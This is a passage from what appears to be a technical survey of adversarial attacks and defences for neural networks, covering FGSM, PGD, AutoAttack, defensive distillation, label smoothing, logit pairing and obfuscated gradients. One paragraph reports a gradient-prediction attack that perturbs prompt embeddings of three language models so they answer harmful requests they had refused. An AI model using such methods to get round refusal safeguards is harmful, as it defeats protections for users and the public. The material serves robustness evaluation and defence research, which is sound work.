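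PGD repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale and recomputes the gradient each time.

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit. This is the projection. Then clip it to the valid range, as in FGSM.
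5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The new gradients matter when features interact. Suppose a classifier has two classes and two input features, and an attacker who changes the features by a and b reduces the margin to

m = 0.5 − 5a + b(1 − 20a).

At the original input, the margin falls when a rises and when b falls. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM therefore sets a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. But the effect of b reverses once a passes 0.05, so the margin ends at 0.1 and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.03 also starts by lowering b. By the third step the gradient for b has changed sign, so PGD starts to raise b. The margin is −0.03 after five steps and −0.1 after eight, so the attack succeeds within the same budget.

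PGD can still get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest within the budget, so experimenters often run it from several random starting points. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used 50 steps from each of 10 starting points, which takes up to 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

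PGD also became the standard attack for adversarial training. *Auto-ART* credits Madry and colleagues with the usual formulation, in which an inner search finds the input change that raises the loss most and an outer search finds the weights that minimize that loss.

### AutoAttack

The experimenter has to choose PGD's step size, number of steps and loss, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

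APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, continuing from the best point so far.

APGD-DLR works the same way but uses a different loss, based on the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 0 and −1, with the first class correct, the ratio is 2/3. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves this ratio unchanged but makes the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanish. Large logits alone therefore don't weaken this attack on very confident networks, such as those trained with negative label smoothing.

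FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error by stepping repeatedly towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that lower the margin, so it can find errors in a network whose gradients mislead the other three attacks.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART*, they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of those papers had already used attacks with many steps, so multi-step attacks can also overestimate robustness. *Auto-ART* attributes the overestimates to poorly tuned attacks and gradient masking.

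AutoAttack also misses adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* describes a later attack by Guo and colleagues that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses what they call imbalanced gradients, which can occur when a loss, such as the margin, is a difference between two terms. If one term has a much steeper gradient, it can pull an attack in a poor direction. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that are safe from every attack within the budget.

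### Whether networks are nearly linear along the attack

If a deep network's loss were exactly linear within the budget, PGD could not improve on FGSM. Two papers from 2019 tested how close the loss is to linear and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) trained many convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. They trained some on one-step attacks, some on seven-step PGD, and others with a direct penalty on the input gradient, which should be equivalent to one-step training for small perturbations. They varied the strength of each method, then attacked all the networks with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range.

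A network's average gradient norm almost determined how often PGD could change its prediction, regardless of how the network was trained. One-step training and the matching gradient penalty gave nearly identical results at every strength. Even training on seven-step PGD gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, meaning the size of the gradient at the original image explains most of it.

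Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used first-order reasoning to correct a prediction by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had argued that an attack's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to the number of features n. But networks usually start with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, so the effect should grow only as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks. To test it after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Clean accuracy stayed the same, while the gradient norm grew in proportion to √n and PGD succeeded more often. Sufficiently strong PGD training removed this growth.

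Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, looked at single images instead of averages. A ReLU network divides its input space into many pieces and is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one piece to the next. They applied it to the line from an image to a misclassified FGSM version of it, and to a line of the same length in a random direction.

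The FGSM line crossed many pieces, usually more than the random line did. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for roughly a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the FGSM line, because crossing many pieces would matter little if their gradients were similar. They found an average difference of more than 250% and concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption.

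Some of that difference may come from the loss function rather than the network. The paper describes the gradient at the original image as the one FGSM uses, which would make it the gradient of the loss. In the logistic classifier with 100 features, FGSM at a budget of 0.25 lowers the margin from 2 to −0.5, and the gradient of the cross-entropy grows to five times its starting size along the way. On average over that path, it differs from the starting gradient by 184%. Yet the logit is linear, so no component of the gradient changes sign and no other attack within the budget does better.

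A gradient can also change greatly without changing how fast the loss rises along the FGSM line. Suppose the gradient at an image is (1, 1), so FGSM raises both features equally. If the gradient becomes (3.5, −1.5) further along the line, it has changed by 250%, but its entries still add up to 2, so the loss keeps rising at the predicted rate and the first-order estimate of the loss after FGSM is exact. But FGSM is no longer the best attack, because lowering the second feature would now raise the loss faster.

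The two sets of results are compatible because the size of the gradient can predict how vulnerable a network is on average, even if its direction at the original image soon stops being the best one to follow. The PGD attacks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used a small budget, changing each feature by at most 1.3/255, about a sixth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The first-order estimate grows in proportion to the budget, while the bound on its error grows with the budget squared, so the relative error could be six times as large at 8/255.

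The training method affects how linear a network is. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance in networks trained for robustness with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains on provable bounds. We expect FGSM and PGD to give closer scores on such networks. Training on FGSM examples can have the opposite effect.

### How training on FGSM can defeat only FGSM

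FGSM training can lower the loss on attacked images without making the network more robust. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' network learned to identify the label from the perturbation, which they called label leaking.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues described a form of gradient masking in which networks trained on one-step attacks develop sharp bends in the loss very close to the training images. The gradient at the image then reflects the local bend and is a poor guide to the loss further away. Attacks that use this gradient are weak, but adversarial examples made with another network still work. A one-step attack that starts with a small random move away from the image also works, because the gradient is more informative there.

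Wong, Rice and Kolter found in 2020 that training with FGSM from a random starting point within the budget could make networks about as robust as training with PGD, with much less computation. They also discovered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness partway through training. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, report that when this happens, accuracy under the one-step attack usually becomes perfect and accuracy under many-step attacks drops to zero within a few updates of the weights.

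Kim and colleagues, whose work Park and Lee summarise, attribute the problem to FGSM training using only full-size changes. For example, if an image has one feature with the value 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, FGSM training may teach the network to classify 0.5 and 0.6 correctly but leave a band of errors between 0.54 and 0.58. PGD with steps of 0.02 lands in this band, which FGSM always skips by moving straight from 0.5 to 0.6.

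Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed later in 2020 that random starts do not reliably prevent the collapse. They linked it to a loss of local linearity, meaning that the gradients at an image and at a nearby point no longer point in similar directions. Their remedy, gradient alignment, adds a penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned, but it makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. Park and Lee had to raise the penalty's strength from the published 0.2 to 1.0 to stop their own network from collapsing.

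Park and Lee propose a faster remedy, which applies the sign step inside the network as well as at the input. Backpropagation to the input already computes the gradients of the inner layers, so the method takes about as long as FGSM training. To first order, it penalises the L1 norm of those inner gradients, which should keep the loss closer to linear. They report higher robust accuracy than most other fast methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, measured with PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

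Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would mistake catastrophic overfitting for success. To guard against this, Wong and colleagues regularly measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell.

### Soft labels in one-step training against sparse attacks

Zhong and colleagues studied one-step training against sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of strong sparse attacks both with and without gradients. The attacks altered 20 of each image's 1,024 pixels. A network trained on one-step sparse attacks had a robust accuracy of 0%, compared with 36.2% after training on 20-step attacks.

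This failure differs from the band of errors in the example above. Zhong and colleagues applied one-step perturbations at different fractions of their full size. One collapsed network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy dipped to 69.1% with a fifth of the perturbation and rose to 90.4% with all of it. Sparse-AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, and no fraction of the one-step perturbation came close to that. They conclude that the one-step attack changed the wrong pixels, so methods that adjust only the size of the change cannot solve the problem.

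They argue that training also suffers because the attacked loss changes abruptly with the network's weights. A tiny change in the weights can make the attack choose entirely different pixels, which makes the training gradient jump. They call reducing these abrupt changes "loss smoothing". It makes the loss smoother with respect to the weights, whereas defenders usually want smoothness with respect to the input.

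The method's two main components are soft labels and a trade-off loss. Soft labels, which come from the network's own predictions, provably can lower the bound on how fast the attacked loss changes with the weights. In self-adaptive training, the target for an image is a running average of past predictions for it. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training that includes both components, uses the prediction for the clean image as the target for the attacked one. The trade-off loss is a weighted average of the clean and attacked losses, and it lowers the bound on the jumps in the gradient.

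| Training method | Robust accuracy, one-step training | Robust accuracy, 20-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked loss, hard labels | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| Trade-off loss, hard labels | 2.6% | not given |
| Attacked loss, self-adaptive soft labels | 29.3% | 55.5% |
| TRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |
| TRADES, self-adaptive soft labels and noise | 63.0% | 65.5% |

The soft labels prevented the collapse, which the trade-off loss alone had not done. But self-adaptive training also gives images different weights, so the soft labels may not account for the whole improvement. With all the additions, one-step training took 50 minutes instead of more than five hours and scored 2.5 points below the best 20-step result. Its accuracy on clean images was 82.5%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary 20-step TRADES.

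These results are stronger evidence for soft labels than most of the FGSM scores are, because they come from attacks much stronger than the one used in training. Training still used an attack, but the soft labels made it possible to use one that takes little compute. The results do not carry over directly to ordinary label smoothing, where the targets are fixed instead of varying with the image, or to FGSM's limit on how much each feature can change.

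### Attacks with approximate gradients

FGSM discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only the sign. Two papers from 2026 suggest that an attacker does not need all of the signs either.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip backpropagation during the attack. They first train a linear model to predict the input gradient from the values in one of the network's inner layers. The attacker then runs the network forward only as far as that layer, predicts the gradient and takes the usual sign step. The team tested this on three language models by making small changes to the numerical vectors that represent a prompt. An attack counted as successful if the model answered a harmful request it had previously refused.

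On one model, replacing the exact gradient with the predicted one lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%, but the attack processed 12 times as many prompts per second. On the other two models, the success rate fell from 24.5% to 11.6% and from 18.6% to 15.4%. The predicted gradient kept between about half and four-fifths of FGSM's success. The loss was greater on a second set of prompts, where success on one model fell from 22% to 4%.

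Taking more steps did not make up for the inaccuracy of predicted gradients. Ten-step PGD succeeded nearly three times as often as FGSM on each of the three models when it used exact gradients, but its success rates with predicted gradients were only 3.9%, 18.7% and 15.4%. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors compound from step to step.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, consider an attacker who sees only the predicted class and so cannot compute a gradient, but can search for its signs. The attacker starts with a pattern of plus and minus signs and measures how far the image must move in that direction before its class changes. The attacker then flips the signs in one block of pixels at a time and keeps each flip that shortens this distance. After enough queries, the pattern approaches the signs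 that FGSM would use. A hard classifier, which returns only a class, therefore slows the attack but does not completely hide the gradient.

Liu and colleagues choose the first pattern from the image's frequency content and flip regions that follow this pattern instead of equal blocks. They report that this saves many queries. They also cite a finding from the earlier SignHunter attack that the signs of the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries are enough for a success rate above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

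Large gradient entries contribute most to the rise in the loss, which makes this result less surprising. If the entries are Gaussian, the largest quarter by magnitude accounts for about 52% of their total absolute value. An attacker who knows those signs and guesses the rest at random can expect about 52% of FGSM's first-order effect, as much as FGSM achieves with about half the budget. In the classifier with 100 equal weights, knowing a quarter of the signs would give only a quarter of the effect. A defence that only makes the gradient less accurate may therefore offer little protection, especially if a few features have most of the influence.

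### When FGSM is the right tool

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is the only attack a tester needs. It is also a good first test of a deep network, because only the networks that pass it need to be tested with PGD and AutoAttack.

FGSM is also useful for producing many adversarial examples quickly. On the language model with the 12.6% success rate, Ciosek and colleagues obtained 0.65 successes per second with exact FGSM and 0.18 with ten-step PGD, although PGD succeeded on far more of the prompts. This speed also makes FGSM attractive for adversarial training, as long as someone regularly checks the network with PGD.

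An FGSM score can help to check stronger attacks, even on a network where FGSM alone is too weak a test. PGD should succeed at least about as often as FGSM at the same perturbation budget. If it succeeds clearly less often, either its settings are poor or the network's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples, and the PGD score is not a reliable measure of robustness.

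## Experiments in which the attacker knows about the smoothing

An adaptive evaluation is used to find out whether an attack failed because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack searched badly. The tester assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence, works out why the standard attacks fail against it, and changes the part of the attack responsible, which may be the loss, starting point, step size, number of restarts or gradient computation. The tester keeps the budget the same because the defender's claim was about that budget.

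Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and the gap may be small for one network and large for another. A smoothed network can therefore be more accurate than an adversarially trained one under FGSM but much less accurate under a stronger attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several signs that an attack is failing for reasons other than robustness:

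- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

The last sign is the clearest, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog, so any failure comes from a flaw in the attack. Some of the smoothing results from fixed attacks already showed such signs. For example, doubling the attack's budget lowered the accuracy of one of Goibert and Dohmatob's linear classifiers by only seven points.

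### Defensive distillation

Engineers originally used distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one, by training the small network on the large one's output probabilities. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a defence by keeping both networks the same size. The method divides the logits by a constant temperature T before the softmax, which moves the probabilities closer together. The training has four steps.

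1. Train a first network on hard labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

The soft labels indicate which classes an input resembles. A badly written 7 might get a label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", whereas a hard label would push the network towards full confidence in "7". Papernot and colleagues also noted that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

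The experiments tested the defence with a saliency-map attack, which picks the most influential features of an image and changes up to 112 of them, each by a large amount. For 100 test images from each dataset, the attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
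| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points at every temperature. A year later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported a similar result for FGSM in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

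### Why the gradients vanished

The sensitivity argument treats the logits as fixed, but training changes them. The second network has to match its labels after its logits are divided by T, so it learns logits about T times larger than usual. When T returns to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. On average, the absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

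Suppose the true class leads every other class by 5 after the division by 100. Without the division it leads by 500, and each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. 32-bit arithmetic cannot store positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds these probabilities to 0 and the true class's probability to 1. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, and FGSM returns the original image. In exact arithmetic with two classes, the larger scale would not have changed FGSM's output.

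Papernot and colleagues found that after distillation at T = 100, the mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the measurement is better evidence of a numerical problem than of smoothness.

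### How attackers recovered

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the saliency-map attack with small changes. The original attack uses the logits and treats all changes in them as equally important, so raising a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 counts as much as lowering the leading class from 10 to 0, although only the second change noticeably affects the probabilities. Larger logits make this problem worse. The distillation experiments had used the probabilities instead, but then the gradient vanishes.

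Carlini and Wagner used the probabilities but divided the logits by T before the softmax. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images. They note that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to the distilled network.

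Their longer paper from the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids the softmax altogether. For a target class t, its attacks minimise the size of the change plus a multiple of

max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ),

where κ is the lead that the attacker wants the target class to have. A difference between logits keeps a usable gradient however large the logits are. These attacks succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

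The attacks have no fixed budget, so the size of the change matters as much as the success rate. With random target classes, the largest change to any feature averaged 0.16 on ordinary MNIST networks and 0.18 on distilled ones. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.013 for ordinary networks and 0.023 for distilled ones. The paper calls the results for ordinary and distilled networks approximately equal, which is fair for MNIST but understates the difference on CIFAR-10. Even so, 0.023 is below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

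The paper also tests the effect of temperature directly, using two attacks on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. Under the new Euclidean attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had not moved the adversarial examples further away.

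An attacker can also fool the distilled network without using its gradients. Adversarial examples built against an ordinary network fooled the distilled one nearly every time if the attacker demanded a large enough lead, κ, for the target class. This required a κ of 40, compared with about 20 for fooling another ordinary network.

Dividing the logits by T repaired other attacks but did not make FGSM effective again, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. Rounding was therefore not the only thing that stopped FGSM's single gradient step. FGSM's failure is still no reason to trust the defence, since attacks with more steps found adversarial examples for every image. A follow-up paper, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepts that attackers can evade the original method, links this to gradient masking and proposes a variant.

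### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

Ordinary label smoothing makes the logits smaller, so it does not cause the numerical failure seen in distilled networks, but the FGSM and PGD scores of networks trained with it can be just as misleading.

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that a small MNIST network trained on hard labels had 0% accuracy under FGSM, while the same network trained with label smoothing had 99.03%. They then trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with smoothing so strong that the true class received 0.19 of the label and each other class 0.09. They chose this strength because it gave the best accuracy under 20-step PGD.

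They attributed the effect to the shape of the loss. As in Goibert and Dohmatob's theorem, the smoothed loss penalises wide gaps between the true class's logit and the others, so training limits their size. For these labels, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. The observed logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 for hard labels.

Fu and colleagues used an example with one input feature to connect the narrow range of logits with failed attacks. In the smoothed network, the decision boundaries lie further apart, so an attack that lowers the true class's logit can use up its budget before reaching one. The narrow range alone cannot explain the wider spacing, because rescaling the logits does not move the boundaries. Fu and colleagues write that they have not found the underlying reason.

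Their experiments are more informative than the explanation. They attacked the smoothed network and two adversarially trained networks at a budget of 8/255 and measured the following accuracies.

| Attack | Label smoothing | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
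| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| APGD-CE | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| ODI | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

The smoothed network looks the safest under every standard attack, but FGSM does more damage to it than 20-step PGD, a warning sign that it may be less safe than it looks. Going from 10 to 20 PGD steps raises its accuracy by 11 points, because the attack's steps become smaller as their number grows. Fu and colleagues suggest that large steps help an attacker escape a misleading local direction.

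The last three attacks in the table get around the smoothing in other ways. MultiTargeted restarts 18 times and aims at different wrong classes. APGD-CE starts with large steps. ODI (output diversified initialization) restarts 20 times from points chosen to give very different logits. All three beat label smoothing, though none was designed to. ODI needed about 400 steps per image to reduce the smoothed network's accuracy from 75% to almost nothing, while the network trained on PGD stayed within eight points of its FGSM score.

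The "AA" column in Fu and colleagues' results covers only APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Running all four would give the same accuracy or lower. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, gives as one reason for combining attacks that some fail dramatically on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

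A further test used the optimisation attack from the distillation work, with a Euclidean budget, and varied where the search started. The smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the search started from the original image, but only 8.49% when it started from a black image. The network trained on PGD scored 43.14% and 42.12% respectively. The original image was therefore a particularly bad starting point for attacking the smoothed network, and it is the only one FGSM uses.

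An attacker can also use another network's gradients instead of the smoothed network's. Fu and colleagues made PGD images with an ordinarily trained network, and the smoothed network classified 8.15% of them correctly, compared with 74.83% when the images were made with its own gradients. The network trained on PGD images classified 85.15% of the transferred images correctly.

They still consider label smoothing worth trying when someone quickly needs a low level of defence, since it takes little effort and preserves clean accuracy. Given the transfer result, that advice applies only against attackers who cannot train an ordinary network for the same task, and very few people are unable to do so for CIFAR-10, at least.

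### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced logit squeezing, the penalty on large logits that Shafahi and colleagues tested alongside label smoothing. It also proposed training a network to give similar logits to pairs of images, either two unaltered images (clean logit pairing) or an image and an adversarial version of it (adversarial logit pairing). Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

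Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained networks with logit pairing methods and searched for better PGD settings in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). As in the original experiments, they combined logit squeezing and clean logit pairing with noisy training images. For MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, they compared PGD's default of 40 steps of size 0.01 with 200 steps of size about 0.2.

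| Network | Default PGD | Larger steps, 1 start | Larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing and noise | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Ten thousand starts of 200 steps each require two million gradient computations per image, which few real attackers would run. But the experiment was meant to test whether adversarial examples exist. If one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, ten starts will find it only 1% of the time, while 10,000 will almost always find it. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss reached from each start and found images for which only a few starts led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error.

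They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the effect of small random changes to the input instead of using backpropagation. With a single start, it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy. The obstacle was therefore the loss itself, which had many local peaks where a search could get stuck.

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack reversed the ranking of logit squeezing and adversarial training. At a budget of 16/255, default PGD left 27.0% accuracy with logit squeezing and 16.0% with adversarial training, while longer attacks with 100 starts left 1.7% and 6.7%, respectively. Squeezing combined with noise can therefore look much more robust than adversarial training when it is actually less robust. The test did not use the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked at 8/255, so it does not show how those networks would have scored.

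In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the method's released ImageNet network at 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The network took more steps to attack than an undefended one but was no more robust in the end. The method's designers accepted the result but said that the 27.9% accuracy they had reported came from other networks, which they had not released.

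Engstrom and colleagues point out that this method keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and trains with targeted attacks, so it doesn't minimise the worst loss within the budget. Its training still includes an attack, though, and the method kept some robustness on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, its accuracy was 88.9% even after 10,000 starts of the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to adversarial training barely raised robust accuracy, from 16.3% to 16.5%, and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

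### One-step training with adversarial soft labels

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2019) combines soft labels with a real attack by changing both the image and its label during training. To change the image, it starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and takes one step towards the wrong class with the highest probability. Wang and Zhang used this target and the random start to avoid label leaking and gradient masking.

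The label also moves in the direction that raises the loss. The method takes some weight from the true class and gives most of it to the classes to which the network assigns the lowest probability, since those raise the loss most. The most probable wrong class gets almost nothing. If all wrong classes are equally probable, the result is ordinary label smoothing. The defender chooses only how many times larger the true class's share must be than any other class's. With ten equally probable classes and a factor of 9, the true class keeps half the label's weight.

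The paper reports 63.7% accuracy against 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2% for standard PGD training. On SVHN, the figures are 59.1% and 42.1%. The experiments also included attacks with 1,000 steps and with a margin loss.

These tests are much stronger than FGSM, and including an attack in training probably does give some real robustness. But the tests do not show how much of the 16-point lead is real, because the label-smoothed network of Fu and colleagues also withstood PGD with both losses before its accuracy collapsed under attacks with better starting points.

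Wang and Zhang designed the method to make the gradient small, arguing that if it is extremely small, gradient-based attacks will probably fail however many steps they take. But such attacks had already failed on distilled networks that weren't robust. Wang and Zhang's measurements also show how much the loss gradient depends on confidence. In the undefended network, its average squared length was 23.6 on correctly classified images and about 7,400 on misclassified ones.

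### Obfuscated gradients and averaging over randomness

The gradient masking in label-smoothed networks is a by-product of training. Other defences contain a component that necessarily spoils the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call the result obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step, such as rounding the pixels, that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. The attacker can still run the rounded image through the classifier but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. Since rounding changes the image only slightly, this gradient is close enough to be useful over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this technique "backward pass differentiable approximation".

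*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, such as when a defence repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. The attacker can avoid the long computation by describing the image with a different, suitably chosen set of variables.

*Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets the right answer for one random draw, which may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation of the input and F_y gives the probability of the true class, then

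∇ₓE[F_y(t(x))] = E[∇ₓF_y(t(x))],

so the attacker draws many transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients before taking a step. The attacker has to know how the defence chooses its transformations but not which one it will choose next. The attack on noise-averaged classifiers uses the same idea.

Averaging gradients over many random draws can make a sign-based attack much stronger. Suppose that for every feature the average gradient is 0.1 and individual draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Because wrong signs cancel right ones, a single-step attack then has about 8% of its full effect on a linear classifier. An average of 100 draws gives the right sign 84% of the time and 68% of the full effect. With 1,000 draws, almost every sign is correct. A defence tested only with single draws can therefore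 look strong just because its gradients are noisy.

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of those to between 0% and 9%, excluding any adversarial training the designers had added. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy, although its principle offered no protection in theory.

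The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and a variant that trains partly on another network's adversarial examples kept 15% at half that budget. The study did not cover certified defences.

### Smooth activation functions

Smoothing the activation function has held up better. Xie and colleagues reported in 2020 that replacing ReLU with smooth activation functions in adversarial training improved robustness under strong attacks, and argued that ReLU's corner weakens this training. Yu, Su and Zhu's 2026 experiments with AutoAttack only partly fit these findings, since robust accuracy peaked at a moderate sharpness and fell above and below it.

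The corner matters because ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit's input crosses zero. A tiny change can switch units on or off, so the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. In adversarial training, this makes it harder to find a damaging image and then to adjust the weights. Softplus spreads the jump over a range of inputs. The settings that worked best for Yu and colleagues correspond to α between 16 and 40. The derivative climbs from 0.27 to 0.73 over an interval 0.125 wide at α = 16 and 0.05 wide at α = 40.

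Gentler bends would make the gradients even more reliable, but they also bring the network closer to a linear function and limit what it can learn. That may be why robust accuracy falls with the gentlest bends, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

Smooth activations also help the attacker. With distillation, label smoothing and logit squeezing, the defender's advantage shrank or disappeared when the attacker found a better search direction. A smooth activation should make that direction easier to find, yet robust accuracy rose. Gradient masking should make the direction harder to find. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, which makes masking a less likely explanation for Yu and colleagues' results.

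The other difference is that the networks in both studies were trained on adversarial images, and the smooth function made that training work better, whereas label smoothing and logit squeezing were meant to make such images unnecessary. Like the smooth activations, the self-adaptive soft labels that Zhong and colleagues used against sparse attacks improved training on adversarial images.

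## Experiments that change the input before or against the attack

Some defenders leave the classifier as it is and move the input instead, using FGSM's own step in the opposite direction. FGSM computes

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

and the defender computes

x' = x − η·sign(∇ₓL(x, ŷ)),

where η is the size of the defender's step and ŷ is the class that the classifier predicts for x. The minus sign lowers the loss, so the classifier becomes more confident in ŷ. This is the targeted attack from the first section, aimed at the class the classifier already prefers.

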